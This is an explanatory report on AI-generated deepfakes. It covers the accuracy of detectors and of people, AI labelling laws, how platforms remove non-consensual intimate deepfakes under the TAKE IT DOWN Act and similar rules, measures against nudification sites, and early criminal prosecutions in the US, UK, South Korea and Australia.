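California's AI Transparency Act puts more pressure on platforms. The legislature passed it in 2024, and a 2025 amendment moved its start to August 2, 2026. Providers of generators with more than a million monthly users must put a hidden disclosure in images, audio and video, giving the provider's name, the system and version, the time and a unique identifier. They must also offer a free detection tool and let users add a visible label. The amendment also gave other companies duties that begin later.

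| Who | EU AI Act, Article 50 | California's act |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a generator | Must mark images, audio, video and text | Must mark images, audio and video if it has over a million monthly users |
| Large platforms | Encouraged to keep marks | From January 1, 2027, must show users provenance data and not knowingly strip it |
| Sites offering models for download | No marking duty for a bare model | From January 1, 2027, may not knowingly offer generators that lack the required disclosures |
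| Camera and phone makers | No duty | From January 1, 2028, must offer a way to mark genuine recordings |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | $5,000 per violation, with each day counting separately |

The platform rule addresses the failures Indicator found, and the rule for cameras and phones could eventually make signed photos common. The rule for download sites comes closest to what WITNESS wanted from the EU. It could keep unmarked generators off the main sites, where most people would look for them. But users can still switch off the marking after downloading a model, and the rule doesn't cover the copies of Stable Diffusion that people already have.

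## How reliably can fakes be detected?

When a file has no readable mark, a platform can judge it only by its content. Detectors are classifiers that estimate from that content whether the file is synthetic.

### How a detector learns

Developers train a detector on files they know to be real or synthetic. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe building one for images in *WildAIGC-Bench*. They added a small classifier to an existing neural network. The network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the classifier turns those numbers into a score. They trained both parts on three collections of photographs and AI images. Training raises the scores of fakes and lowers those of photographs, with most weight on the pictures the detector gets wrong. Any picture that scores above 0.5 counts as fake.

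The better of the detector's two versions had an average balanced accuracy of 95% on eight earlier test collections. Balanced accuracy averages the share of fakes a detector catches and the share of real files it accepts, so guessing gives 50%. On fakes that had circulated online alongside news stories, its balanced accuracy was 61%, and it caught only 23% of the fakes.

A detector can learn any difference between the real and generated examples it is trained on, even one that has little to do with AI. It may learn one generator's faint noise pattern, which won't appear in the next generator's output. It may also learn a difference that comes from how the examples were collected, such as real and generated videos having different frame rates. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes much of the field's apparent progress to shortcuts like these.

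Sharing a file also erases traces, because platforms compress uploads. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, separated this effect from the effect of new generators. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random real file, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. One detector fell from 0.74 on an older benchmark to 0.63 on new, uncompressed videos. Another, which looks for fine noise, fell only from 0.98 to 0.93 on the new videos, but dropped to about 0.5 after five simulated reposts on services such as TikTok and WhatsApp. A third was never very good, but stayed near 0.69 throughout, even after reposting.

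### Tests on fakes from the internet

Most early benchmarks used fakes that researchers had made themselves. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024. Most came through TrueMedia.org, a free detection site popular with journalists, or from posts on X. A team of seven labeled them, tracing the original source where possible.

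Chandra and colleagues tested deepfake detectors on a new collection of videos, audio and images. The AUC of open-source detectors was on average 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on their original test data. The best commercial tools correctly classified 78% of videos, 89% of audio and 82% of images. The audio figure is probably too high, because the team had used commercial detectors to help label some doubtful clips. The open-source video and audio detectors improved a lot after the team retrained them on part of the collection, but they still struggled with speech over music and with videos that mixed real and fake faces.

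*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin et al., September 2025) tested commercial tools on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes, which also includes genuine files that people had wrongly called fake. The best image tool was right 93.5% of the time. On video, all three tools were less accurate than always answering "fake", which would have been right 81.5% of the time because most of the videos were fake. Hive's tool missed about two-thirds of the fake videos. Lin and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to flag real videos, but their figures imply that Hive accepted 29 of the 32 real ones. Hive's scores separated real videos from fake ones better than the other two tools' scores did, so a different cut-off might have helped, but users rarely have enough files of known origin to choose one.

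In the newest image test, published in October 2026, Yu and colleagues compared 24 detectors on 600 AI-made or AI-edited images and 638 photographs of similar subjects. The ten conventional detectors caught 28% of the fakes on average and wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs. General-purpose AI models did better, and the best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60% and wrongly flagged 1.6%.

These models can use knowledge of the world as well as pixels. Kimi K3, for example, rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the wildfire. The models also use the text around a picture. When cropping removed both evidence of AI generation and the text of the claim from 12 posts, their average detection rate fell by 45 percentage points. Some of the models may also have been trained on the debunked pictures, which would make their results better than they would be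 on a new fake.

Small edits were the hardest to detect. The collection includes 20 edited pictures whose originals are known, and in 17 cases most detectors accepted both versions as authentic. One edit removed two parked vehicles from a photograph that someone then submitted as proof of having cleared a fire hazard. None of the 24 detectors both flagged that edit and accepted the original.

For video, Liu and colleagues tested 18 detectors in November 2026 on 10,000 clips, about 70% of them fake. When they set each detector to flag only 1% of real videos, the best caught 14% of the fakes and sixteen caught 4% or less. The researchers made the fakes themselves and simulated reposting, so this is less direct evidence than a test on clips collected from the internet. They tested only detectors with published code, and commercial tools may do better.

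The results for speech are just as poor. For *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) collected 28 hours of real and fake recordings of 180 public figures, in 14 languages and from seven platforms, and tested 11 detectors on them. They measured each detector's equal error rate, which is its error rate when it is set to miss fakes as often as it flags real speech. Guessing would give 50%. All 11 detectors scored between 40% and 50%, including one that had scored 0.15% on a standard laboratory test. Training that detector on more varied speech reduced its rate to 28%, which is still too high for most uses.

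Vendors report much better numbers. According to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), Neural Defend's models made three errors on 4,524 files, an accuracy of 99.93%. This doesn't contradict the result from Li and colleagues, who didn't test commercial products. The 89% that Chandra and colleagues measured is better evidence of how a commercial tool handles audio from the internet, though it dates from 2024.

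### What people can tell unaided

People do little better than guessing. Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024) combined 56 papers covering 86,155 participants in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*. Their preprint, *As good as chance*, reports average accuracy of 55.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.9% to 62.1%. Accuracy was 62% for audio, 57% for video, 53% for images and 52% for text. It rose to about 65% in experiments that gave people training, AI support or other help.

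*Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), a newer review of 36 studies of still pictures of faces, estimates human accuracy at 56.1%. It concludes that people beat chance, while Diel and colleagues conclude that they don't, though the two estimates are almost the same. Someone who is right 56% of the time is not much use as a safeguard.

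### One fake in a thousand

As with watermark detection, most flags can be false alarms when fakes are rare. If r is the share of files that are fake, c is the share of fakes the detector catches and f is the share of real files it wrongly flags, then

Share of flagged files that are fake = (r × c) ÷ (r × c + (1 − r) × f)

Suppose one file in 1,000 is fake, and a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real files. Out of a million uploads, it would flag 900 fakes and 9,990 real files, so about 8% of the flagged files would be fake.

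The table shows the same calculation for the best image and video results above. The last two columns cover files that someone already has reason to doubt, and assume that half of them are fake.

| Detector | Fakes caught | Real files flagged | Flagged files that are fake, if 1 in 1,000 is | Flagged files that are fake, if half are | Unflagged files that are fake, if half are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
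| Hypothetical | 90% | 1% | 8.3% | 98.9% | 9.2% |
| Best on images (Yu and colleagues) | 60% | 1.6% | 3.7% | 97.4% | 28.9% |
| Best on video (Liu and colleagues) | 14% | 1% | 1.4% | 93.4% | 46.5% |

A platform that deleted everything the hypothetical detector flagged would therefore remove 11 genuine files for every fake. It could still use the detector to decide what its moderators look at first. They would review 10,890 files instead of a million, and each would be 83 times as likely to be fake as a random upload.

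A newsroom or a court usually examines one disputed file, so a flag means much more, but the absence of a flag can mean very little. With the best video detector, almost half of the disputed files that passed would be fake, only a slightly smaller share than before the test.

These figures also depend on the disputed file resembling the test files. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary camera faults, such as a lens hunting for focus, raised one detector's false-alarm rate by 39 percentage points. An expert who tells a court that a tool wrongly flags 1% of real videos should therefore know whether that rate holds for shaky, compressed phone footage. The expert should also explain that a 1% false-alarm rate does not make a flagged video 99% likely to be fake, because that likelihood also depends on the other evidence. It is often better to find the original and check who published it, as Chandra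 and colleagues did.

### When real recordings are called fake

Detectors could also help against the liar's dividend, the support politicians gain by falsely calling real stories misinformation. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured it in five survey experiments with over 15,000 American adults, who saw reports of real political scandals followed by invented responses from the politicians. False claims of misinformation won more support than apologising or staying silent, and they worked across party lines. In one experiment, a fact-check could eliminate the gain.

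In experiments reported in Schiff and colleagues' 2023 working paper, politicians' false denials worked against written reports but were largely ineffective against video. That may have changed, because video generators have improved since then and viewers now have more reason to believe a politician who calls a video fake.

Some evidence suggests that trust in genuine recordings is falling. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged whether voice clips were real. Compared with a similar game in 2021, accuracy on fakes fell slightly, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people increasingly distrust authentic speech. However, some of the real clips came from collections that didn't exist in 2021 and may be harder to judge, which could explain part of the drop.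 The players also chose to play a game about fakes, which probably made them more suspicious than people are in daily life.

Lawyers have already argued in court that recordings might be fake. In a lawsuit over a fatal 2018 crash, Tesla's lawyers wouldn't confirm that Elon Musk had made recorded statements about the company's Autopilot system, arguing that he was a frequent target of deepfakes. In 2023 the judge rejected this reasoning because it would let any public figure disown what they had really said, and tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions about the statements under oath. A lawyer for Guy Reffitt, the first person tried over the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, suggested that video evidence might be faked, but the jury convicted Reffitt in March 2022.

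In both cases the court could test the recordings in other ways, such as by questioning witnesses. Checking a leaked clip is harder for a voter who hears a politician deny it the night before an election. If a detector found nothing wrong with the clip, that would be little evidence that it was real, since so many fakes also pass.

### Where detection helps

Detection should work best where an organisation controls how it receives the file and can tolerate mistakes. A bank that checks a new customer's face through its own app gets a close view of one face, before any platform has compressed the video. If the detector wrongly flags a real customer, the bank can ask for another proof of identity. Incode, one of the tools that Lin and colleagues tested, was designed mainly for such checks. Its AUC on political images was only 0.53, which suggests that a tool's performance in one setting may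 not predict its performance in another. Newsrooms can treat a flag as a reason to investigate further, and moderators can use flags to decide what to review first.

Detectors are much less useful to people shown in intimate deepfakes. They often miss photographs in which AI has changed only the clothing, because the face and the background are real. Of the 15,902 images in the 4chan study by Cui and colleagues, Hive's commercial detector recognised 13,539. The researchers' own classifier for such edits found the other 2,363, or 15%. The share that Hive missed may be larger or smaller, since the researchers' classifier could have missed some edits or mistaken some real nudes for fakes.

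That classifier needed only 206 training images, so platforms could build something similar. But no detector can determine consent. Even if a detector were perfect, removing everything it flagged would delete synthetic pictures that adults made of themselves and leave up real nudes that a former partner posted out of revenge.

If a school believes a faked picture is real and a detector misses the edit, the victim is worse off than before the test, because the school now has a result that appears to confirm the picture.

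## How well do platforms find and remove intimate deepfakes?

No detector can tell whether the person in a picture agreed to it, so platforms mostly wait for that person to complain. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. The victim first has to learn that the images exist, perhaps from a friend, a stranger or a casual search. If the abuse continues, she may pay a lawyer or a company that scans the web for new copies. She then has to find a way to report them on each site, and some sites offer none. Platforms can take months to answer, and images often stay online for years.

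Until May 2026, the main federal law that could force an American platform to remove an adult's intimate images was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). It requires platforms to remove material promptly when the copyright owner sends a valid notice. Photographers own the copyright in their photos, so the law helps people whose selfies leak, but it is much less useful to someone whose face an abuser has taken from another person's photo. The notice must also include the sender's full name and address, which a victim of harassment may not want to give.

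### Fifty pictures on X

Li and colleagues tested whether the legal basis of a complaint matters. They generated 50 realistic nude images of people who don't exist and posted them on X. Posing as the people depicted, they reported 25 of the images under X's own policy against non-consensual nudity and 25 as copyright violations. X removed all the images reported under copyright within 25 hours and temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted them. In three weeks, it removed none of the images reported as non-consensual nudity and took no action against the accounts that had posted them.

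The sample is small, but the contrast is too large to be due to chance. If X had removed 11% of the images reported under its nudity policy, the chance of it leaving up all 25 would have been about 5%, so the true rate was probably lower. If X judged whole accounts instead of single images, the test contained only five decisions, and a rate as high as 45% would fit the result. The researchers also limited how many people saw the posts, and X may respond faster to a picture that is spreading.

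*What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026) quotes the lead author's conclusion: "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." The experiment supports this for copyright, but a new takedown law might not work as well, because X already had a routine for handling DMCA notices, having received more than 150,000 in 2021, and copyright owners can sue a platform that ignores them.

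### The 48-hour rule

Section 3 of the TAKE IT DOWN Act created a similar duty for intimate images, real or fake, from May 19, 2026. The Act separately makes it a crime to publish such images. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) says the duty covers websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for users' content, which probably includes messaging and gaming platforms. A valid request needs a signature from the person shown or someone authorised to act for them, enough information to find the image, a brief good-faith statement that it is non-consensual, and contact details, but not proof of identity.

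The platform must then remove the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the rule and can seek civil penalties of $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026).

The deadline runs from the removal request, not from the upload. Li and colleagues note that attention to online content usually peaks within 30 hours, so a platform can obey the law and still act after most of the audience has seen the picture. The rule would not have kept the pictures from Berry's classmates, but it could have shortened her long wait for Snapchat to remove them.

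Most large platforms now at least give victims a way to report intimate deepfakes. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* checked 16 apps and platforms three times in the week before the law's deadline and found a way to report them on all but Apple's App Store. Some were awkward to use. Bluesky's option was under "Adult content" and seemed to require an account, which a victim may not have.

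Indicator also cites a review by Cornell student Rachel Keels that found that ads for paid services can push the free forms down the search results. Paying for help can also be risky. In October 2026 the FTC (2026) sued a company that sold help to victims of sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish intimate images. The agency said the company had misled customers into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks, and a court temporarily halted its business.

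### Enforcement since May

The FTC (2026) wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and X, the week before the deadline. On May 19 it opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore removal requests or offer no way to make them. The next day the FTC (2026) sent warnings to 12 nudification sites that seemed to lack a removal process. FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still invited complaints on September 23. No lawsuit or fine under Section 3 appears to have followed by early December, and the agency doesn't seem to have published the number of complaints.

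Nobody seems to have repeated the Michigan experiment under the new law either. It would now be harder to run, because requesters must state in good faith that the image is non-consensual, and researchers could not honestly say that about an invented person or a consenting volunteer. Victims' organisations could instead record when they sent real requests and when the images disappeared. The FTC suggests that platforms number each request and send updates on it, so the platforms should already have much of the data.

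The EU's Digital Services Act also makes platforms respond to notices, but it sets no fixed deadline, according to Shultz and colleagues. Its risk-assessment duty doesn't cover the 200 sites in their search, which are small and often based outside the EU. Britain, like the United States, has adopted a 48-hour limit. A deadline has little effect on a site whose owner is anonymous and out of reach, so the American and British rules should work best on companies with offices and revenue to lose.

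### False reports

A fast deadline may also lead platforms to remove too much. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told Indicator that the short deadline, the large penalties and the Act's protection for platforms that remove legal material in good faith encourage them to "just remove it". She worries about false reports against political speech, trans people, and sex workers who agreed to the publication of their images. She also expects platforms close to the government, particularly X, to face little punishment. Such critics have some reason for concern, since President Trump told Congress in 2025 that he would use the bill for himself too.

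Suppose a moderator thinks a doubtful removal request has a 5% chance of being valid. If the FTC punished every wrongful refusal, refusing would cost the platform an average of 0.05 × $53,088, or about $2,650. If it punished one in 1,000, the average cost would be about $2.65, which may still be more than the post is worth to the platform. Removing the post carries no legal penalty. The pressure to remove both legitimate posts and real abuse therefore depends heavily on enforcement.

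Section 3 covers only intimate images, so a moderator can usually see that a request to remove a political cartoon or a news clip is invalid. But a moderator can't see whether the people in an image consented, so consensual pornography remains exposed to invalid requests. Copyright law lets people send a counter-notice to get their removed posts restored, but Section 3 has no such step. Orrick advises platforms to tell the poster about the decision, which would give them a chance to object.

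There are no figures yet on false requests under the Act. In the Michigan experiment, however, X removed every picture and suspended all five accounts after receiving 25 copyright notices from people who did not exist. The researchers had made the images, so nobody lost lawful speech, but a malicious sender might have had the same success. Li thinks mandatory fast removal could work against abuse but also cause collateral damage.

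Even so, leaving an intimate deepfake online does more harm than wrongly removing a picture. An adult performer can complain about a removed post or upload it again, but a victim can't undo the fact that strangers have seen the deepfake. That favours a short removal deadline combined with a right of appeal.

### Blocking the next copy

Removing one copy of an image does not prevent someone from uploading it again. Hash matching can detect repeat uploads by comparing a file's fingerprint, or hash, with those of known images. StopNCII, a free service run by the British charity SWGfL, lets adults make hashes of intimate images of themselves, real or fake, and shares the hashes with partner platforms. The partners include Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and OnlyFans, according to The Star's *Google plans partnership to fight nonconsensual images* (2025). These platforms can block a matching upload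 without anyone having to view or report it.

UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025) reported that the list had nearly doubled in a year and that the service had supported over 785,000 cases, or about 2.5 images per case. These figures reflect demand for the service, but they don't include how many uploads the partners blocked. The number of blocked uploads would be the best measure of what the list achieves, especially alongside the number of copies that got through.

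Hash matching has particular weaknesses against deepfakes. The victim needs a copy of the fake to make a hash, and someone with a nudification tool can use the same photograph to produce a new fake in minutes, which would pass because its hash is different. Li and colleagues point out that edited copies can also get past the filters. Section 3 only requires platforms to remove "known identical" copies, so a victim may have to report a cropped version separately. Orrick notes that it is also unclear how hard a platform must look for copies.

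Platforms can't compile a list of adult victims' images themselves. Ding and Suresh explain that the police can collect CSAM for such lists because every sexually explicit image of a child is illegal, whereas an intimate picture of an adult may be lawful. An adult's image is therefore listed only if the victim comes forward. Hashes don't help on sites that don't use them, or in private groups where victims can't see the pictures.

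### Search results that outlive the pictures

Victims can also ask a search engine to delist a page, which removes it from the results but leaves it online. Google's form has an option for content that falsely shows the person in a sexual act. In September 2025, Google announced that it would use StopNCII's hashes to find such images in Search over the following months (PPC Land, *Google teams with StopNCII to combat intimate image abuse*, 2025). The Star reported that advocates thought this was overdue, since other large platforms had joined StopNCII earlier. If it works well, victims won't have to find and report every page themselves.

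Some search results remain even after authorities close a site. Shultz and colleagues found in late September 2026 that Google still returned results from seized domains for 26 members of the European Parliament. For ten of them, the results came from a site seized almost four months earlier. The pages no longer open, but the listings still tie the politicians' names to the sites. Under EU privacy law, people can ask for erasure only one web address at a time.

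Shultz and colleagues recommend that search engines delist a whole domain once the authorities have seized it. This seems an easy improvement, because nobody would need to judge individual pictures or worry about false reports.

Search engines also lead people to the material. Ding and colleagues report that the independent researcher Genevieve Oh ran 6,000 Google searches that combined the names of 100 public figures with the word "deepfake". More than 99% returned a deepfake pornography site on the first page. This shows how easily people looking for deepfakes could find them, but it is weak evidence of what ordinary searches for a person's name return.

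### The companies behind the sites

Ding and colleagues list 11 kinds of technology that intimate deepfakes depend on, from training data to payment processors. They point out that the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers only one of these, the platforms that distribute the images. The others include ordinary businesses that could withdraw their services. Of the 85 nudification sites that Lakatos and Mantzarlis reviewed, 62 used Amazon or Cloudflare to host or deliver their pages, and 53 let users sign in with a Google account.

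Nudification sites get many of their customers through advertising. On June 11, 2025, Meta announced new measures against these ads, including technology to recognise them. Indicator and the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies online disinformation, then found 4,215 ads for 15 nudification services that had run on Meta's platforms since that date. The ads reached 359,547 users in the EU and Britain. Meta had deleted many of them before the reporters contacted it and removed hundreds more afterward, but one operator whose ads it had blocked had already run another 330 through other accounts.

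EU law requires large platforms to show who paid for an ad, but on Meta's platforms some of these advertisers gave names such as "ddd" and "111". Indicator found more accurate names on ads shown in Singapore and Taiwan, so Meta can apparently get better information where it chooses to or has to. Checking advertisers' identities would also make it harder for a blocked operator to return under a new name, which deleting individual ads does not prevent.

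Attorneys general from 47 US states and territories wrote to payment companies and search engines in August 2025, asking them to stop serving sellers of intimate deepfakes. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reviews earlier research and concludes that payment controls have limited effects on problematic content, because sellers switch to cryptocurrency, obscure advertising networks or payment outside the platform. Sellers who switch may still lose some customers, such as teenagers who have a bank card but no cryptocurrency, though nobody seems to have measured how many.

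App stores take a cut of what apps earn, so they have a financial reason to be slow to remove "nudify" apps. In October 2026 Apple explicitly banned apps that hide nudification features behind ordinary photo editing. In *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, the campaigner Sherman (2026) dismisses the change because Apple's rules already prohibited such apps. Sherman cites a Wired investigation, published two weeks after the change, into more than 400 apps that could make sexual deepfakes. Sherman also cites an estimate that Apple and Google made $3.9 billion from "nudify" apps, but this greatly overstates the income from abuse because it counts general apps such as Grok, whose subscribers mostly pay for other things.

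### What happened after MrDeepFakes closed

MrDeepFakes, then the best-known site for deepfake pornography, with over 650,000 users, closed in early May 2025 after a supplier withdrew. It had opened in 2018, about a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum. NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) reported that a notice on the site said a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service and that the loss of data made it impossible to continue. According to 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*, it is unknown which company withdrew or why. The House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act a week earlier, but nobody has confirmed a connection.

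Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied whether the two events reduced activity elsewhere. They counted weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025 on 4chan's board for adult requests and on two other pornographic forums, which they call A and B. To estimate what would have happened otherwise, they used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of the sections on the same site that had nothing to do with deepfakes:

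Gap in a week = posts in the deepfake section − (w₁ × posts in section 1 + w₂ × posts in section 2 + …)

The weights w are never negative and add up to 1. Software chooses them so that the mix follows the deepfake section as closely as possible before April 28, 2025, the day of the House vote. A large gap after that date suggests that something affected the deepfake section alone. To judge whether the gap was unusual, the researchers repeated the calculation for every other section as if it were the affected one, then ranked the results. If the deepfake section ranked first of 27, p is 1/27, or 0.037.

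| Section | What they counted | Average weekly gap | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.100 |
| Forum A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 0.037 |
| Forum A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 0.037 |
| Forum B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 0.020 |
| Forum B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 0.018 |
| Forum B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 0.535 |
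| Forum B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 0.167 |

Activity rose in most of the sections and did not clearly fall in any. On 4chan, the lowest possible p-value was 0.100, because only ten sections were available to rank. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read 1,000 opening posts from that board and classed 86% as requests for intimate deepfakes, so its posts are a fair proxy for demand. Forum B's "AI-generated" tag is a poorer proxy, since it can include pictures of people who don't exist.

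They conclude that the pressure mostly moved activity to other sites. That probably explains some of the increase, but they did not follow individual users, and the size and timing of the increase suggest another cause. MrDeepFakes had gathered 48,734 posts in about seven years, or about 134 a week. Even if all of that activity had moved to forum A, it would account for less than a fifth of the 737 extra posts there, unless MrDeepFakes had become much busier near its end. The rise on forum A also began in mid-March, before either event. Image and video generators improved quickly in 2025, which would have increased deepfake posts without affecting other kinds of pornography, and the synthetic control can't separate that effect from the effect of the closure.

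The study therefore gives little reason to think that closing the site caused more abuse, but it is decent evidence that the closure did not reduce abuse overall. It also doesn't measure how much the closure helped people already shown on MrDeepFakes. One supplier's decision removed tens of thousands of posts at once, without a request from any victim, although users may have kept copies.

The study also does not test the 48-hour rule, which took effect almost eight months after the data end. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence of takedowns on any of the three sites during their study. Checking whether that changed after May 2026 would be a good test of the law, since these forums, unlike Facebook or TikTok, have built part of their audience on the material the law requires them to remove.

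## Have criminal laws against intimate deepfakes been enforced?

Taking down an intimate deepfake does not punish the person who made it. Legislators have tried to punish makers through criminal law, but they disagree about when the crime begins.

| Law | Making | Sharing | Possessing or viewing | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | No | Yes, and threats to share | No | Knowing publication, no consent, no public concern, and harm intended or caused | 2 years, or 3 if the victim is a minor |
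| England and Wales | Yes, and requesting | Yes, and threats to share | No | No consent and no reasonable belief in consent | 6 months for making, requesting or basic sharing; 2 years for threats and for sharing to cause distress or for sexual gratification |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | That the act was against the person's will | 7 years; 3 for possessing or viewing |
| Australia, federal | Only if someone transmits the result | Yes | No | Knowledge of the lack of consent, or recklessness about it | 6 years, or 7 if the sender also made the fake |
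| EU directive on violence against women | Only if the maker then publishes | Yes, if accessible to the public | No | Intent, no consent and likely serious harm | Each country must allow at least 1 year |

A university student who makes a fake nude of an adult classmate and shows it to nobody commits a crime in England and South Korea, but not under US or Australian federal law. The EU directive doesn't require member states to criminalize this.

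The American offence is part of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which also created the 48-hour removal rule. According to WilmerHale's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live*, the offence covers knowingly publishing intimate images, real or fake, and threatening to publish them. The public-concern test protects material such as news reporting. Like the DEFIANCE bill, the Act covers fakes only if they could pass for real.

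According to NAAG's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, all 50 states restrict the sharing of intimate images without consent, but many of those laws don't cover AI fakes. Ohio, where the first federal conviction took place, has no law specifically on deepfakes.

In England and Wales, sharing intimate deepfakes has been a crime since January 2024, and making or requesting them has been a crime since February 2026. The sharing offence covers both real and faked images, so a conviction total for it would not show how many cases involved AI.

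South Korea changed its law most sharply. Until October 2024, prosecutors had to show that the maker of a deepfake intended to distribute it, as NPR's *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* (2024) describes. Legislators dropped that requirement, raised the maximum sentence from five years to seven, and made it a crime to possess, buy or view sexual deepfakes.

Australia's federal offence covers transmitting intimate deepfakes. Dreyfus, then attorney-general, told parliament that it would apply when the sender knows that the person shown does not consent, or is reckless about whether they do. New South Wales law goes further, and the state's Department of Communities and Justice lists creating, sharing and threatening to make such material as crimes.

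The EU directive sets a minimum that member states may exceed. It requires them to punish making material accessible to the public, so it may not cover a fake sent privately to one person. Member states have until June 14, 2027 to write the directive into national law, and until then any enforcement depends on each country's existing laws.

### The Strahler case

In *Fake Images and Real Victims*, Beck uses court records to reconstruct the case of James Strahler in Ohio. After a woman ended a relationship, Strahler sent her violent voicemails and nude images of herself, some real and some made with AI, while he was one of the friends comforting her. He admitted sending the messages when local police questioned him two days after she reported them.

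Officers charged him with misdemeanours in January 2025, and he was soon released under an order not to contact her. In April her colleagues began to receive the images. Police brought more misdemeanour charges, and he posted a $50,000 bond. More women reported harassment in June, when the FBI took over and arrested him. By then he had targeted at least six women over about six months and sent a fake sex video of one woman and her father to her co-workers.

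Strahler pleaded guilty in April 2026 to one count of publishing digital forgeries, two of cyberstalking and one of producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio called him the first person convicted under the TAKE IT DOWN Act (*Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*). It said he had put the faces of boys from his community into sexual images and posted more than 700 images to a site dedicated to child sexual abuse.

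On September 8, 2026, a judge sentenced the defendant to 15 years, as Cole (2026) reported in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. The deepfake offence can account for at most two of those years, or 13% of the sentence, because that is the maximum for publishing a fake of an adult. Each cyberstalking count normally carries up to five years, and producing obscene images of children carries between five and twenty. The Take It Down Act became law on May 19, 2025, so prosecutors could apply it only to the last few weeks of the harassment.

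Similar offenders received similar terms without a deepfake charge. In July 2026 an Iowa man got 15 years for receiving child pornography and 11 counts of cyberstalking, in a case that included AI-made images of 13 minors (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Iowa, *Montezuma Man Sentenced to 15 Years in Federal Prison*, 2026). A Chicago man who harassed six former partners but faced no child-imagery charge got four years (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Illinois, *Chicago Man Sentenced to Four Years in Federal Prison for Cyberstalking*). Two cases can't establish a typical sentence, but they suggest that Strahler would have spent many years in prison even without the Act.

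Because Strahler pleaded guilty, the court also didn't have to decide how realistic a fake must be to fall under the Act. His first victim could tell that some of the pictures were fake because they looked glossy and mismatched and the body wasn't hers. A defendant who goes to trial may well argue that fakes of that quality don't meet the Act's definition.

### Charges for the deepfake offence alone

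Two other American cases will test the offence more directly, because the defendants are accused only of violating the Act. On May 20, 2026, prosecutors in New York announced charges against a 51-year-old from New Jersey and a 20-year-old from Texas. In *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, alleges that the older man published at least 360 albums of deepfakes showing about 90 women, and that the younger published about 113 albums showing about 50 women, some of whom he knew. Both are presumed innocent, and each faces up to two years in prison.

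Beck had found only these three federal defendants by July 2026, 14 months after the law took effect. State prosecutions would add to the number. Beck thinks the Act has been useful against the most prolific offenders but doubts it will do much to prevent isolated cases, such as a former boyfriend making a few images.

The government has also used the Act to seize websites. On June 11, 2026, federal authorities seized two domains that hosted hundreds of thousands of deepfakes of famous women, including politicians and journalists. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, reports in *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* that Italian police alerted U.S. authorities, who shared their evidence with France, where police arrested a man in Nice.

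Seizing a site's web address requires only that a judge find probable cause, so it can work when the operator lives abroad. It also takes far more images offline than prosecuting one uploader does. But it leaves the files untouched, and an operator who stays free can open another site. The French arrest therefore probably mattered as much as the seizure.

### The first Australian sentence

William Yeates, a 20-year-old from Adelaide, was the first person prosecuted under Australia's 2024 law. He took photos from a teenager's social media account, turned them into sexual images and videos, and posted them on X and another site with abusive captions. He pleaded guilty to two counts of the deepfake offence, two of harassment and one of making personal data available.

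On October 27, 2026, Judge Anne Barnett sentenced him to two years and three months and suspended the whole term on a three-year good behaviour bond of A$500. He must also pay the victim's medical expenses. The Queenslander's *'Degrading': deepfake porn offender spared time in jail* (2026) reports the judge's reasons. She called the offending particularly serious because the material could reach a very large audience and stay accessible indefinitely. The victim had first seen her school graduation photo on a pornographic website, and she still needed psychological support. The judge weighed this against his youth, guilty plea, remorse, treatment, mental health diagnoses, clean record and low risk of reoffending.

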